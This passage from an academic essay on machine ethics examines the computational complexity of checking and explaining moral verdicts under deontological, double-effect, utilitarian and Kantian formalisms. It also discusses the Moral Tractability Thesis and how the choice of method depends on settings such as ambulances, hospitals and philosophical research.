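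Contrastive explanations are easier to compute. For a decision tree, a program can check every leaf with the opposite verdict, count how many facts would have to change to reach it, and choose the leaf with the lowest count. This takes polynomial time, although the corresponding problem for neural networks is NP-hard. The result is useful because people often ask for this kind of explanation.

Lindner and Möllney's program took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain a double-effect verdict, but was very fast at explaining a do-no-harm verdict in a case with two people. Lindner and Möllney attribute the delay to the program listing every sufficient reason. Even do-no-harm explanations would become slow in larger cases, because each further consequence doubles the number of possible reasons for permission. The symmetric trolley case had four possible reasons, and a case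 with 30 consequences would have more than a billion.

For a forbidden action, the numbers are much smaller. One consequence that is bad and caused by the action is enough to forbid it, so 30 consequences give at most 30 sufficient reasons, each with two parts. A full reason for permitting an action has to cover every consequence. "Refraining does not cause the death of person 1" is short only because it leaves out the other consequences.

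One could accept a reason that gives the same verdict in, say, at least 95 percent of the cases it covers. Such reasons can be shorter but are harder to find, because adding a true fact may lower the probability of the verdict. For example, morphine may be permissible for nearly all patients in pain but for hardly any who are also allergic to it. Bassan and colleagues report that finding even a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that approximating the size of the shortest such reason is also hard, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Listeners who rely on such a reason will also mispredict the verdict in up to 5 percent of the cases it covers.

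A system's general behaviour can be easier to explain than a single verdict. Bassan and colleagues prove that, given a fixed set of past cases, a program can find in polynomial time a subset-minimal set of features that largely determines the verdicts across those cases, even for a neural network. A hospital could use this to teach staff which features usually affect its advisory system's verdicts, but a patient who asks about her own treatment needs an explanation of that one verdict, which can be harder to compute.

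### Why permission is harder to prove than prohibition

One can prove that the six-action plan that turns off a patient's oxygen is impermissible under do-no-harm just by naming the harm and the two actions, P and B, whose removal avoids it. Someone else can check this by running the full plan and the shortened one, ten steps in total, without knowing how anyone found the evidence. For a plan of 30 actions, the same check takes fewer than 60 steps.

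Now suppose the plan also has to satisfy "*p* or not *q*" and "not *p* or *q*" before **G** turns the oxygen on. No choice of *p* and *q* makes all four statements true, so the oxygen ends up off whichever actions the agent skips, and the plan is permissible. We can prove this by checking all four combinations of *p* and *q*. With 30 variables, the same method would require checking more than a billion combinations.

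There may be a cleverer proof in a particular case, but probably not in every case:

1. Suppose that every permissible plan had a short proof that a program could check in polynomial time.
2. The problem of deciding whether a plan is permissible would then be in NP.
3. That problem is co-NP-complete, so a program can quickly translate every problem in co-NP into it. Every problem in co-NP would therefore also be in NP.
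4. Exchanging "yes" and "no" shows that every problem in NP would also be in co-NP, so NP would equal co-NP.

That is possible but unlikely. Double effect has the same asymmetry, because its test for using harm as a means is also co-NP-complete.

| Principle | Evidence that a plan is impermissible | Evidence that a plan is permissible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | One bad action | The label of every action |
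| Do no harm | A harm, and the actions whose removal avoids it | No short proof in general |
| Double effect | A failed simple condition, or a harm, a goal and the effects whose deletion defeats the goal | No short proof in general |
| Utilitarian | A better plan, which may be too long to write out | No short proof in general |

Under the deontological principle, anyone can check whether a plan is permissible or impermissible by reading the labels. Neither verdict has a short proof in general under utilitarianism. A better plan would prove the original impermissible, but it can be exponentially long, and if there were always some other proof that was short, NP would equal PSPACE.

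A quantified Kantian logic can be even more lopsided. In FULL, a maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows, and deriving the contradiction proves this. Proving that a maxim is permissible requires showing that no contradiction follows. A small model in which all the premises are true would show this, but in first-order logic there may be no finite model or other finite proof.

This is the general case, but some permissible plans have short proofs. In Benninger's fourth puzzle, the train crash happened at time step 1, so no later move could have prevented it. A program that used this fact would have had to test very few versions of the plan.

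The asymmetry matters in practice because permission is usually the verdict that people most want to check. Benzmüller and colleagues describe an architecture in which a planner proposes actions and a separate ethical reasoner assesses them before the machine carries them out. Anyone can test the reasoner's evidence if it wrongly forbids an action, but if it wrongly permits one, the only evidence may be a record of a very long search. After an accident, a short proof can show that a robot caused avoidable harm, but there may be no short proof that a robot acted permissibly, so investigators should not treat the lack of one as a sign of guilt.

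### Ways out and what each one gives up

Restricting the language makes some of these problems easy. Some of Lindner and Möllney's principles are Horn formulas (rules without "or" in the conclusion) or lists of clauses with two alternatives each. They plan to exploit this, because programs can test in polynomial time whether such formulas can be true. Do-no-harm has the second form in their logic, which handles one cause at a time, yet checking it for plans is co-NP-complete because the check covers every combination of actions. Restricting the language sacrifices neutrality, because some principles don't fit it, and some faithfulness when several actions cause a harm together.

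Limiting the planning horizon reduces faithfulness. As Lindner and colleagues point out, judging a whole plan lets a utilitarian accept an early loss for a larger gain later. A program that looked only one day ahead would reject a vaccination, because the sore arm comes before the protection. This loss of faithfulness matters less where nobody can predict the distant effects.

Computing verdicts in advance means that the work is done before anyone needs a decision. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) assumes that the rule is already expressed as a suitable circuit, such as a diagram of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. A program can then compute a formula that captures all the sufficient reasons for a verdict in time proportional to the size of the circuit, even if there are exponentially many reasons. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) adds algorithms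 that extract only the shortest reasons from circuits of a restricted form. But the circuit may be enormous, and changing the principle means building a new one, so this approach loses much of the benefit of neutrality. It also doesn't solve the problem of omitted facts.

How much faithfulness an approximation sacrifices depends on where it is used. Benninger tried a planner that steers away from all harm, regardless of who caused it. As a moral principle this would be absurd, since it would rule out every plan in the fourth puzzle, where a crash is unavoidable. But Benninger used it only to guide the search and still checked complete plans exactly. The program then had to check 1 complete plan instead of 5,619, but the running time fell only from 809 to 775 seconds because the slow final check remained.

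Testing a random sample of shortened plans can also approximate the final check. This can prove that a plan is impermissible, but not that it is permissible. If only one of the 2³⁰ versions of a plan avoids the harm, a sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. Sampling therefore gives up checkability for verdicts of permissibility, which already lack a short proof.

Finally, a machine can hand the case to a person. Bringsjord and colleagues want their robots to suspend action if the provers reach no verdict, while human overseers investigate using an interactive proof system. This is slower, and if the overseers decide without completing a proof, there is no proof to check. It may also affect how people see the machine. *Felix Lindner Publications* summarizes a 2018 study by Lindner and Hanna Stellmach in which 80 people watched a video of a robot deciding a moral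 dilemma. Participants who did not know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same action if it expressed uncertainty. The robot in the video made the decision itself, so people might react differently to one that asked for help.

### Should a theory demand what no agent can compute?

Each of these compromises departs from what some moral theory seems to require, but Stenseke suggests that the theory may sometimes be at fault. The Moral Tractability Thesis states that moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral cognition are subject to the limits of tractable computation, given some reasonable model of human moral cognition. "Tractable" here includes problems that are hard in general but manageable when some part of the input is small.

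Stenseke proposes four uses for the thesis. It could serve as a standard for theories that aim to guide action, help to decide when an agent is responsible for a wrong act, direct experiments on human moral thinking, and point towards the theory that makes the best use of limited resources. The first use is the most controversial. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory that aims to guide an agent should ask only for what the agent can do.
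2. An agent with limited time and memory cannot solve intractable problems, except in small cases.
3. Some theories ask agents to solve such problems, for example by requiring the best of all possible plans.
4. These theories therefore fail as guides and need revision.

The usual reply is that a theory can be an account of what makes acts right without being a procedure for deciding what to do. A delivery company can define the best route as the shortest one, even if no computer could find it in time. A utilitarian can define the right act as the one with the best results and still advise an ambulance driver to follow simple rules, because people would die while the driver calculated. Stenseke recognizes this possibility and notes that act utilitarianism is often called "self-effacing" because people may produce more good by not following it.

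The reply also casts doubt on the third premise. Utilitarianism requires agents to *perform* the best act, which is different from identifying it. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe is still physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers. Complexity theory can't settle the philosophical question of whether "ought implies can" requires only this ability or also knowledge of which act to perform.

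The argument does not refute utilitarianism as an account of what makes acts right. Stenseke's version is compatible with this, because it applies to a theory only to the extent that the theory aims to guide action. A stronger version would have the odd result that whether a theory is true could depend on the power of the computer running it.

The reply is less useful to programmers, who need a procedure. If they replace the search for the best plan with a faster rule, they can no longer call the machine faithful to utilitarianism on the grounds that it carries out the theory's calculation. They have to show that the rule's results come close to the best possible, and measuring the gap exactly may require the search they wanted to avoid. Stenseke adds that compromises between optimality and feasibility may themselves need moral justification. For example, someone has to decide how many bad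 outcomes are acceptable in return for an answer within a second.

The thesis seems most useful for judging responsibility. Suppose a robot chooses a plan that injures someone, and investigators find a better plan after a week of computing. By utilitarian standards the robot's plan was wrong, but no robot could have discovered this in the ten seconds available. The fault may then lie with whoever gave the robot so little time, or with nobody.

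### Five methods compared

The ratings below are rough because nobody has tested these five methods on the same cases. "Label checking" refers to the deontological principle for plans, and Olson's FULL represents quantified Kantian logic.

| Method | Comprehensibility | Checkability | Neutrality | Faithfulness | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label checking | High for labelled acts, low for new ones, because the labels give no reasons | High, because anyone can read the labels | Low, because nothing but the labels can affect the verdict | Low, because the label omits why an act is wrong | High, because one pass through the plan is enough |
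| Double effect on plans | Medium, because the conditions are familiar but the test for means covers many versions of a plan | High for prohibition, lower for permission | Medium, because the same model serves five other principles | Medium, because it separates means from side effects but depends on how the modeller divides the facts | Medium, because it is co-NP-complete but quick if few actions cause the same harm |
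| Utilitarian planning | Medium, because sums are easy to compare but the absence of a better plan is hard to see | Low in long plans, because neither verdict has a short proof in general | Medium, because the same model serves five other principles | High for a utilitarian who cares only about the final state | Low in the worst case, because it is PSPACE-complete |
| Quantified Kantian logic | Medium, because derivations can be short but readers need the notation and background facts | High for prohibition, lower for permission, which may have no finite proof | Low, because it is built around one test | Medium, because it keeps the universal law but depends on how someone words the maxim | Uncertain, because a prover may never halt |
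| Higher-order embeddings | Low without training in logic | High if a prover finds a proof or a counterexample | High, because users can change both logic and theory | Variable, because it depends on the theory that the user writes | Uncertain, because the logic is undecidable, although provers often succeed |

The high speed rating for label checking leaves out the work of choosing the labels, which might take a committee months.

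### How the choice depends on the use

A self-driving ambulance may have a fraction of a second to decide whether to swerve. It can't wait for a person, and stopping may be as harmful as moving. Label checking combined with verdicts that engineers computed and tested in advance suits it. It could also check do-no-harm for very short plans. At the speed of Benninger's program, checking all 256 versions of an eight-action plan would take about a twentieth of a second.

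Explaining the ambulance's decisions can take longer than making them. If the ambulance records the facts it used, investigators can run a slow program afterwards, and even several minutes per explanation would be acceptable. They could also apply a more faithful principle to the recorded case and change the labels if the verdicts differ.

A hospital adviser usually has minutes or hours, and a doctor makes the final decision. Comprehensibility matters more here, and the adviser can easily hand hard cases to the doctor, who is already involved. Double effect is a reasonable choice for short treatment plans. When the adviser rejects a plan, the doctor may also be able to use its evidence to identify what to change, such as a drug that causes the harm. The doctor still has to check that the plan would work without that drug.

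Neutrality between ethical theories is also valuable in a hospital. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that overseers might use a utilitarian approach for the dosage of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing. A shared planning model would let them do this without describing the ward separately for each theory. They would still have to decide which principle applies when a high dose of painkillers might kill the patient.

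Philosophers who want to know what a theory implies have different priorities. They need an expressive language, they want to compare rival theories, and they can safely let a prover run all night. Higher-order embeddings suit this work. The larger of two case studies by Benzmüller and colleagues formalizes Gewirth's argument for morality, which is far too complex for an ambulance to reason through in the time it has at a junction. A philosopher would find a counterexample to such an argument useful even if the search took a week.
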